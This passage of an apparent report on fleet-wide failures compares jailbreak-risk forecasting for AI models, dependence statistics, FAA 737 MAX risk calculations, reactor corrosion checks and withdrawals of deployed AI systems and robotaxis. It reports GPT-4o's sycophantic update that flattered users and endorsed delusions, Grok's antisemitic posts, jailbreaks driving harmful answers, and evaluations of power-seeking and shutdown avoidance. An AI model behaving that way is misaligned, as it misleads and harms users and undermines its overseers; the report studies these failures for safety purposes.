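For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts of 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which makes it the safer of the two. Its average error was much lower, at 0.06, on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may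 not match what it does as an agent.

These forecasts are more useful than a rule-of-three limit, which would be the same whether or not the model came close to failing. But the tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The fit also uses only ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

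A change in the inputs is the more serious problem. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and do not study what happens if they don't. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that always works, and soon one query in 10,000 uses it. A million queries then produce 100 harmful answers, even if the original forecast was less than one. No line fitted to the old queries could have predicted this. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would pick up gradual changes in use but give no warning of a jailbreak that appears overnight.

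### More data and a more confident wrong answer

An operator with records of several agents on the same tasks can fit a model of how their failures depend on each other, but nuclear engineers found early that such models can give wrong estimates. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, simulated groups of five units in which two, three or all five failed together more often than predicted by a shock model without lethal shocks, which are shocks that make every unit fail at once. Some versions of that model underestimated the probability that all five fail by a factor of about five. Most versions also overestimated the probability that four particular units fail together by a factor of 1,000 or more, and longer records did not reduce this error. Allowing for lethal shocks largely corrected the estimate for five units but not the one for four.

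Suppose an analyst fits a dependence model to the data and uses it to calculate a lower confidence limit for the probability that all the agents succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates this probability, the probability that the limit exceeds the true value tends to one as the sample size n grows. Collecting more data does not reduce the model's error, but it shrinks the margin between the estimate and the limit in proportion to 1/√n.

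Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of three agents that each succeed on 60% of tasks, where any two both succeed on 46.5%. A Gaussian copula, a common statistical model of dependence, fits these figures exactly and implies that all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks and all three fail on 20.4%. They also constructed another distribution that fits the same figures, but in which all three succeed on only 33.0% of tasks and all three fail on 26.5%.

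They then drew data from this second distribution and calculated the copula's lower limit 200 times at each sample size. The limit should have been valid about 95% of the time.

| Number of tasks | Limit valid when the copula is wrong | Limit valid when the copula is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

An analyst who looks only at single agents and pairs cannot tell which column applies. The example is deliberately extreme because it uses the lowest three-way success rate that the pair data allow. A real system may be closer to the copula, but the analyst could not use the pair data to check.

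Bhardwaj and colleagues propose an alternative that makes no assumption about dependence. They measure how often each agent succeeds and how often various groups succeed together, and put a confidence interval around each figure. They then search all the joint distributions consistent with those intervals for the one in which all the agents succeed together least often. If the intervals are right, the true distribution is among those searched, so the result is a valid lower limit on how often all the agents succeed together. The limit was valid in all 1,600 trials of the experiment above.

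This safer method supports only a weaker claim. In real data on four copies of one model, all four succeeded on 53.3% of 717 missions. The lower limit on that rate was 24.6% when calculated from the results for single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when groups of three were added. A limit calculated from single-agent success rates alone is often useless. For example, if four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the limit is zero, because they might never all succeed on the same task.

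The full calculation is impractical for a large fleet, because the number of possible outcomes doubles with each agent. A simpler upper limit works for any number of copies. If the whole fleet fails, any two given copies have both failed, so the probability of losing the whole fleet is at most the probability of losing those two, p² + ρp(1 − p). With p and ρ both 0.01, that is about one day in 5,000. In the model of Liu and colleagues the fleet fails on one day in 10,000, so the limit is not too cautious. The operator still needs sound estimates of p and ρ. Bhardwaj and colleagues also assume that missions are independent, and restrict their guarantee to the model versions, tasks and arrangement of agents that they tested.

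### Producing an estimate

Since no single statistical model can be trusted to estimate the risk of the worst days, an operator should estimate the risk from each shared cause of failure separately. The operator should first list what the copies have in common, including weights, prompts, serving software, data centres and tools, and what could go wrong with each. The operator should then estimate how often each cause might occur and how many copies would fail if it did.

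The operator should base the upper limit on a shared cause's frequency on the number of occasions when it could have acted, such as days or updates. If the cause has never occurred in n occasions, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If it has occurred once, the limit is about 4.7/n. The operator can often check directly how many copies a cause would affect. For example, a developer can send a known jailbreak to a sample of copies, or use an inventory to find which copies depend on one data centre.

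The table gives invented figures for a fleet of a million copies that has been in service for 180 days.

| Shared cause | Record | 95% upper limit on frequency | Copies that fail each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a prompt or serving software | 1 in 180 days | 9.6 a year | 50,000–1,000,000 |
| Widely repeated request that the model handles badly | None in 180 days | 6.1 a year | 2,000–20,000 |
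| Loss of a data centre | None in two years | 1.5 a year | 250,000 |
| Defect that a future date or event will trigger | No relevant record | Unknown | Up to 1,000,000 |

The first three rows are consistent with anywhere from 0 to about 11 days a year on which at least 100,000 copies fail. Narrowing this wide range would take evidence this operator doesn't have. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident in all three at once, the operator can divide the 5% among them, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do with their intervals. This raises the 3 in the rule of three to 4.1.

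The last row should stay in the estimate even though it has no number. Leaving it out would treat an unknown frequency as zero, and the row may include the worst outcome. Deliberate tests, such as setting the clock forward or simulating unusual events, are the best way to reduce this unknown risk, but they can only find triggers that somebody thinks of.

Waiting narrows the range slowly, since another 180 clean days would only halve the limit for repeated requests. Reducing the number of copies exposed to a cause is often quicker. If the operator limited each update to 50,000 copies for its first week, any fault that appeared in that week would stay below the 100,000 mark. A fault with a rarer trigger would still go undetected during the limited release, as Google's did in 2025.

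The operator should also revise the estimate whenever the weights change. It should go back to a wide range for how many requests the model handles badly until the new version has its own test results and time in service.

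## How aircraft fleets are grounded and standardised reactors shut down

When one aircraft reveals a fault that others of its type may share, the regulator has to judge the risk to the whole fleet from very few events and decide whether the fleet can keep flying while the manufacturer works on a fix. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates this risk with a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In December 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the TARAM calculation predicted about 15 more crashes, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

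### From one fault to the risk of a fleet

A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which would replace the 2011 edition, sets out the steps of a risk assessment. An engineer first defines the failure, defect or error that might be dangerous. For the 737 MAX, it was a false reading from a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Such a reading could make software called MCAS push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

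Next, the engineer traces the causal chain, the sequence of events that could lead from the condition to an unsafe outcome such as a crash. Each link has a conditional probability, and multiplying them gives the probability that one occurrence of the condition ends in that outcome. The engineer can end the chain early at an event if past accidents show how often that event kills people. The handbook's example is a broken landing-gear strut. An engineer who knows how often people die when landing gear collapses only has to estimate how often a broken strut leads to a collapse, and can leave out the fires and evacuations that might follow.

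The last ingredient is exposure, which depends on how many aircraft there are, how much they fly and for how long. Multiplying everything gives the fleet risk, which is the expected number of deaths:

Fleet risk = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

F is how often the condition occurs per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ is the number of aircraft and T is the number of days. CP is the conditional probability of the unsafe outcome, EO is the number of people exposed to it, and FIR is the fraction of them who die. Individual risk, the chance per flight hour that a given person aboard dies, is F × CP × FIR.

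Suppose a fleet of 500 aircraft has a fault that occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and each aircraft will fly 10 hours a day for another 20 years. The fleet will fly 36.5 million hours in that time, so the fault will occur 3.65 times on average. If one occurrence in 50 ends in a crash that kills 80% of the 150 people aboard, the fleet risk is 8.8 expected deaths. The individual risk, which is the chance that a given person aboard is killed, is only 1.6 in a billion per flight hour. A fault on only a handful of aircraft adds little to the fleet risk but may be very dangerous for the people on those flights.

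The formula assumes that F stays constant. For parts that wear out, such as metal that cracks with age, engineers instead forecast the number of failures from the age of each aircraft. They also multiply that forecast by the probability that nobody finds the crack before it causes an accident.

### The guideline levels

The FAA compares the results with guideline levels. Those in the draft revision are:

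| Measure | Question it helps to answer | Guideline level |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over its remaining life, with no correction | Is the condition unsafe? | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events |
| Individual risk, with no correction | Is the condition unsafe? | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Fleet risk while a correction is under way | How long can the correction take? | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events (a third of this when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident) |
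| Individual risk while a correction is under way | Does it need urgent action? | 1 in a million per flight hour |
| Individual risk while a correction is under way | Should passenger flights stop? | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

Weighted events count each crash as the fraction of people aboard who die, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. The FAA uses weighted events for aircraft with fewer than 150 people aboard and the number of deaths for larger ones. The two levels, 0.02 weighted events and 3 deaths, agree at 150 people, since 0.02 × 150 = 3.

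In the example above, the fleet risk of 8.8 deaths exceeds the level of 3, although the individual risk is only about one-sixtieth of its own level. The FAA would normally respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft. A Corrective Action Review Board makes the decision, and the handbook states that the levels "are not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action".

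The last row comes closest to a numerical rule for grounding, but it is very lenient for a large fleet. A fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day accumulates 4,000 flight hours a day. At an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour, it would have a crash with no survivors about every 25 days. Long before that point, the fleet would exceed the levels for fleet risk, which call for a correction within a certain time but not for a halt to flights.

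### The 737 MAX calculation

A 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued a directive that told pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft pitch down. FlightGlobal reports that the directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA finished the risk calculation on 3 December, so it assumed that pilots had the directive but Boeing had not changed the software.

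The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* on the MAX gives the main assumptions. The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft over an estimated life of 30 years. One crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. Each resulting crash would kill everyone aboard, plus five bystanders for every 100 aboard.

The FAA predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA's own form, printed in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, lists 2,920.9 deaths. That is about 190 deaths per crash, with about 181 people aboard and nine on the ground. If the crew's response was the only conditional probability in the calculation, the FAA also expected about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet.

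The 2011 guidelines, which applied at the time, set the threshold for an unsafe condition at 0.02 for passenger fleets. The result was 770 times higher, so Boeing had to change the software. This conclusion hardly depends on the guess about pilots, because even if only one crew in 1,000 failed to respond, the prediction would be 1.5 crashes, still 77 times the threshold.

### Why the MAX kept flying

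The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction ready by July 2019. The figure of 15.4 crashes was little help in deciding whether the aircraft could fly until then, because most of those crashes were expected much later, when the fleet would be more than ten times larger.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the short-term risk. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. With about 350 aircraft in service, the chance of another crash before July 2019 was about 2%, and the expected number of deaths was about four, close to the three that the guidelines allowed while a correction was under way. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, said the calculation was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to correct MCAS. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable followed the established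 process.

The short-term conclusion, unlike the long-term one, depends heavily on the guess about how many crews would fail to respond. If one in 10 failed, the expected toll by July would be about 40 deaths, and if one in 1,000 failed, it would be 0.4. The House committee considered the FAA's figure far too optimistic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but the committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, long enough to lose a real aircraft. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

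One simulator session can't establish a failure rate, but the FAA had little better evidence for its own figure. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he once chose such a figure for a different aircraft problem by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

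The crash itself was also evidence of the MAX's accident rate. The MAX had entered service in May 2017, and only about 240 were flying by the time of the Lion Air crash, so the fleet had flown fewer than 200 aircraft-years. One crash in 200 aircraft-years is nearly 50 times the rate the FAA predicted. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but the draft handbook tells engineers to start from the demonstrated rate unless circumstances indicate otherwise. The FAA could reply that circumstances had changed because pilots now had its directive, but then the decision to keep flying relied on a written warning to make the aircraft about 50 times safer.

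FAA officials gave other reasons. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things. Dickson first testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later wrote that the agency had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details of the December calculation, and the committee could not establish which senior officials knew of it.

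### The second crash

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the FAA finished its December calculation. That crash and the earlier one killed 346 people. By the FAA's figures, the chance of a crash in those 97 days was about 1%, so the second crash was strong evidence that the figures were wrong.

On 11 March the FAA issued a notice that allowed the MAX to keep flying, because it did not yet have data to draw conclusions from. By the next day, regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. They had no more data than the FAA, but acted because two aircraft of a new type had crashed in similar ways within five months. That evening the FAA said its review "shows no systemic performance issues".

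The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the aircraft because the accidents looked similar, according to the NZ Herald. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk was more than 13 times what the guidelines allowed, which an FAA official said suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. According to the inspector general's report, as quoted by KTVZ, the engineer's document "was not completed" and did not go through managerial review because detailed flight data were lacking. The FAA had told FlightGlobal in 2019 that a calculation completed on 12 March supported the grounding, but it is unclear whether this was the same analysis.

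A 25% chance in 60 days means about one crash every seven months. For the 387 aircraft then in service, that is about 40 times the rate in the December calculation. Even at that rate, the guideline for stopping passenger flights would have helped little. If each aircraft flew 10 hours a day, the individual risk was about 1.2 in a million per flight hour, an eighth of the level at which the handbook says aircraft should not carry passengers.

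On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA the flight paths of both aircraft overlaid, and they matched. Investigators had also found a part at the crash site that showed the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS activates only when they are. Bahrami told the acting head of the FAA that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon.

The physical evidence linked the second crash to a cause that the FAA already knew about. At the engineer's estimated rate, keeping the whole fleet flying for three days while waiting for that evidence carried a 1.4% chance of another crash, or almost three expected deaths. The actual risk was lower because other countries had already grounded their aircraft. According to AVweb, the FAA said it wanted more detailed data before deciding.

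The grounding lasted until 18 November 2020, when the FAA (2020) published its review of the aircraft's return to service. It took 20 months partly because engineers found other faults while examining the grounded aircraft. The House committee lists wiring that was too close together, flight computers that failed to start after a software update, and debris in the fuel tanks of some new aircraft. The FAA required Boeing to correct the wiring as well as MCAS, and required pilots to train in a simulator. It also checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing (HSToday).

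### No number for grounding

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that FAA engineers have no specific thresholds for deciding whether to ground an aircraft, and added "nor should they be provided". Only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft type, and no calculation limits that power. The FAA refused to discuss the 2018 calculation with the review committee.

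The MAX offers some support for this view, because a threshold based on the December calculation would probably have kept the aircraft flying. That calculation underestimated the short-term risk. A fixed number would also tempt people to adjust doubtful assumptions until they got the result they wanted. But without a threshold, officials under pressure from the manufacturer and airlines can keep waiting for better data. A rule based on observed events instead of calculated risk could avoid both problems, though none existed at the time. It could, for example, require grounding a new type after a second crash if nobody had yet corrected the suspected cause of the first.

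The National Academies criticised the FAA for comparing a single best estimate with the guidelines and largely ignoring the estimate's uncertainty. If the whole plausible range lies above or below the guideline, the decision is clear. If the range includes the guideline, they recommend collecting more data or relying more on other principles, such as safety margins and backups. In the MAX calculation, the range for the fleet's lifetime lay far above the guideline, but the range for the months until July 2019 included it.

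The committee also found that nobody outside the process routinely checked the calculations, and that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The guideline levels were based on accident data from 2002 to 2006.

In 2023 the inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its own process after both crashes. His office made seven recommendations, and HSToday reports that the FAA agreed to all of them. The first was to document how the FAA makes key decisions such as grounding a fleet. Documentation would make clear who receives an engineer's warning and who has to answer it, though it would not by itself produce a faster decision.

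The draft handbook contains several changes:

- After a catastrophic accident, the fleet risk allowed while a correction is under way falls from three deaths to one. On the December 2018 figures, this would have cut the time available for correcting MCAS from about five months to about seven weeks.
- It recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values when an input is very uncertain, and names human reliability as a typical case.
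- The review board should know of, and agree to, any plan that exceeds the guideline while a correction is under way.

The draft still does not handle uncertainty as well as the National Academies wanted. They objected that the FAA varied one input at a time and so missed the combined effect of several uncertain ones. The draft advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs, and warns that setting them all to high values at once would exaggerate the risk. It also tells engineers to avoid deliberately cautious estimates, because these could divert resources from more serious problems. This advice is reasonable for ranking hundreds of minor faults, but it is a poor way to decide whether to ground a fleet, because underestimating the risk may lead to hundreds of deaths, which is far worse than the expense of an unnecessary grounding.

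### How much evidence other groundings required

Regulators have acted on very different amounts of evidence. In the table, the days run from the first event to the regulator's order.

| Aircraft | Events observed | Days to action | Was the cause known? | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | One crash after an engine broke off, then cracks in the engine mountings of other aircraft | 12 | Partly | Inspections and a change in how airlines removed engines |
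| 787, 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | 9 (the day of the second) | No | Redesigned battery in a fireproof enclosure |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | 135 (3 after the second) | Largely | New software, rewiring and pilot training |
| 737-9, 2024 | One panel lost in flight, no deaths | 1 | No, but the failed part was obvious | Inspection of every affected aircraft |
| MD-11, 2025 | One crash after an engine broke off | 4 | No | Inspection and repair by a method the FAA approves |
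| A320 family, 2025 | One brief, unintended descent | 29 | Suspected | Earlier software or a replacement computer |

The number of deaths does not explain the differences in speed. The FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s the day after an Alaska Airlines aircraft lost a panel that filled an unused door opening, although nobody died. It took 135 days to ground the MAX after a crash that killed everyone aboard. The 737-9 decision was easier because the failure was obvious, pilots could do nothing to prevent it, and an inspection could show within hours whether a particular aircraft was safe. With the MAX, the FAA could assume that a trained crew would cope.

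Regulators can lift a grounding without knowing what caused the failure. The FAA grounded the 787 after a battery caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston and another failed in flight over Japan nine days later. Investigators never established for certain why the cells short-circuited. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The FAA accepted this redesign in April 2013 because another battery failure would no longer endanger the flight. This approach works only if engineers can contain the failure whatever its cause.

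In three of the six cases, the main remedy was to check every similar aircraft. This makes sense when a manufacturing or maintenance fault may affect some units and not others. Airlines soon found loose bolts on other 737-9s, which showed that the Alaska aircraft was not the only one with a fault. Checking only a sample would have been much less reliable. If inspectors examine 20 of 171 aircraft and find nothing wrong, more than a tenth of the fleet could still have the fault.

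The regulator also has to decide which units count as similar. A UPS MD-11 crashed in Louisville on 4 November 2025. The FAA grounded all MD-11s four days later, and the following week it extended the order to the DC-10, an older aircraft with a similar engine mounting. Investigators then reported fatigue cracks in the mounting of the crashed aircraft. In January 2026 they reported that Boeing had told airlines in 2011 about four failures of a bearing part in the same mounting on three other aircraft, and had judged that these did not endanger flight. Because the earlier failures had been harmless, it was easy to miss what they implied for the rest of the fleet.

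### One descent and 6,000 aircraft

When every unit runs the same software, inspecting each one shows only which version it has. The A320 recall is the clearest aviation example, and of these cases it most closely resembles copies of an AI model with identical weights.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began to descend without a command from the pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) says the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft diverted to Tampa, where injured passengers went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and asked airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

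On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) lists ELAC B L104 as the affected version and ELAC B L103+ as the acceptable one. Ch-aviation's report mistakenly reverses the two, naming L104 as the version to install.

EASA acted before it was sure of the cause. A copy of the directive, *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320* (2025), calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". But in the worst case, the elevators could move unintentionally and violently enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. The remedy was also quick for most aircraft. They needed a rollback to the earlier software, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, according to ch-aviation's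 *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

EASA let aircraft with acceptable computers keep flying and required the rest to be corrected before their first flight on 30 November. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 were still waiting. The FAA issued a matching order, published in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

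The aircraft flew for 29 days between the incident and the order. Engineers needed that time to trace one brief descent to a software version. They could then remove the danger in a weekend by restoring a trusted earlier version. Boeing had no such version of MCAS to restore, because the MAX had never carried passengers without the flawed design.

EASA (2026) has since attributed the weakness more firmly to "a software update in one of its onboard computers". The update therefore left the aircraft vulnerable, and radiation was the suspected trigger. From 22 July 2026, EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive, clarifying the requirements and giving airlines other ways to meet them.

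Ordinary radiation would most likely disturb one aircraft at a time, so early failures would look unrelated. But a severe solar storm could expose many aircraft on the same day, which made a single incident more worrying than its mild outcome suggested.

### Corrosion in French reactors

France built its 56 reactors to a few standard designs, which saved money and let engineers apply experience from one plant to others. But a fault in a design could also affect many plants at once. In late 2021, the state-owned operator EDF found cracks near welds in pipes at Civaux 1, one of France's four largest and newest operating reactors. The pipes belong to the system that injects cooling water in an emergency. Laboratory tests showed stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and the metal's chemical surroundings together cause it to crack.

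EDF found similar corrosion at the second Civaux reactor. In December 2021 it kept both Civaux reactors shut and stopped the two at Chooz, which have the same design. Soon afterwards it found the same problem at Penly 1, a reactor of a different design. EDF then had to extend its checks beyond the original four reactors, and by May 2022 twelve reactors were out of service for corrosion checks or repairs.

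These checks were much slower than those on the 737-9. A reactor has to be shut down before anyone can examine the pipes, and the ultrasonic tests then in use could not reliably distinguish stress corrosion from harmless marks. EDF had to cut out sections of pipe and send them to laboratories, so checking a reactor could take it out of service for months.

The results did allow EDF to narrow the search. The layout of the pipes was a major factor because it determined the stresses caused by hot and cold water. Sixteen reactors of two designs were the most susceptible, and the other 40 were much less so. The coupling factor was therefore a detail of the design, and being in the French fleet was a poor guide to a reactor's risk.

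EDF and the French nuclear regulator gave priority to inspecting the most susceptible reactor designs and spread the remaining inspections over several years. Shutting down all 56 reactors at once would have caused severe shortages, because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Some unexamined reactors kept running, a risk that was easier to accept because a crack does not usually break a pipe immediately and each plant has other safety systems.

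The cost was still very large. French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in more than 40 years. EDF estimated that the fall in output reduced its earnings by about €29 billion, or roughly €356 per megawatt-hour lost. It lost this much because it had to buy replacement power during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

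Corrosion caused only part of the fall. Maintenance delayed by the pandemic and strikes also kept reactors shut. Before it knew the extent of the corrosion, EDF had forecast output of 330–360 terawatt-hours for 2022, so the shortfall from all unexpected causes was 51–81 terawatt-hours.

In early 2023, EDF found a crack at Penly 1 that the narrower search had missed. It was 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick. EDF had considered that section unlikely to corrode, but the crack was at a weld that workers had repaired during construction. The repair had probably added stresses that the analysis of pipe layouts did not cover. The regulator told EDF to revise its inspection programme, and EDF began checking repaired welds at its other reactors.

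## Cases in which deployed AI has been withdrawn everywhere

EDF needed months to identify which of its reactors had corroded pipes. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers already knows that all copies of a version have the same weights, and it can usually replace or disable them within a day. Cruise and Waymo had similar control over their robotaxis because they owned the cars. The time a withdrawal takes therefore depends mostly on how soon someone notices the problem and who has to agree that it is serious.

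| Case | First signal | Who decided | Time to action | What stopped | Remedy or condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | California's regulator, then Cruise | 22 days in California, 24 elsewhere | All driverless cars | Driverless service never returned |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users' complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring | OpenAI | 4 days after the update began | The new version | Previous version restored |
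| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts on X | xAI | 16 hours after a faulty update | Grok's replies on X | Faulty instructions removed |
| Waymo, April 2026 | An empty car drove into floodwater | Waymo | 11 days to the recall | Service in San Antonio | Limits on driving where flash floods might occur |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A report by Amazon researchers | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | About a day after Amazon told officials | Both models, for every customer | New safety classifier and commitments to the government |

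OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model had no deployed fleet to withdraw.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres.

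Every Cruise car ran the same software, so any of them might have done the same. Cruise later estimated that, without a correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million miles without drivers, so on that estimate the chance of such a crash by then was between 5% and 39%. One crash isn't enough to tell whether the estimate was right or too optimistic.

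California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Officials said that the video Cruise showed them ended before the dragging, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had told the officials about the dragging.

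The department had no power outside California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other state two days later. In early November it recalled the software in 950 cars and corrected how the cars responded to collisions. If the software had been the only problem, driverless service could have resumed within weeks. Cruise instead spent 2024 driving a small number of cars with people at the wheel, and admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

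The department had first tried a partial restriction. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Fewer cars could then have an accident, but each remaining car was as likely to misread a collision as before.

Only one car failed on 2 October, so this was not a common-cause failure. California's regulator inferred a risk to the whole fleet from a single event, as the FAA did with the 737-9. But an airline could inspect a 737-9 and show that it was safe, whereas California's regulator had to rely on Cruise for most of its information about the software and no longer trusted what Cruise said.

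### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a vehicle recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its vehicles have a safety defect, with a plan to correct it. A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updates its cars' software over a network and has sometimes finished the update before filing the recall.

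Waymo's first recall followed a small but clear common-cause failure. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move. The cars ran the same software and encountered the same unusual situation, much as Ariane 5's two inertial reference units sensed the same motion. Waymo updated the fleet by mid-January 2024 and recalled the software in 444 cars the following month.

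The later recalls concern defects that showed up in different places at different times. In late 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The city's school district wanted a partial restriction, with Waymo keeping its cars away from schools when pupils were arriving or leaving until the company could be sure that the cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall instead. All the affected cars had the new software by the time Waymo filed the paperwork, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A recall record like this shows that the remedy was installed, but further driving is needed to show that it works, since the district had complained that five violations came after an earlier update meant to solve the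 problem.

After an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, the company suspended operations in that city and limited its fleet's access to faster roads where flash floods might occur (TTNews, 2026). Because of a defect, a car on such roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), all of which already had the interim remedy. The restriction protected the public while Waymo worked on a better software safeguard.

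In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, and sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that at least 13 cars had driven onto closed freeways, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

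Thirteen incidents before a recall is many more than the one before the flood recall. Incidents will accumulate faster as the fleet grows. The Next Web (2026) calculates that Waymo's fleet grew by close to 90% in about eight months. If each car meets rare situations as often as before, a defect that used to cause one incident a month now causes almost two. The company learns of the defect sooner, but has less time to correct it before the next incident.

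A power cut, rather than a defect of this kind, stopped the most Waymo cars at once. On 20 December 2025, it turned off many traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could cross junctions with dead lights, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many cars asked at once that the answers came slowly. Waymo suspended service in the city and resumed it the next day. A test with one car would not have revealed the problem, because the staff would have had only one request to answer.

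### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users that it endorsed even delusions and destructive ideas.

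OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the new version was not acceptable. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The update had passed through several checks before its release:

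| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
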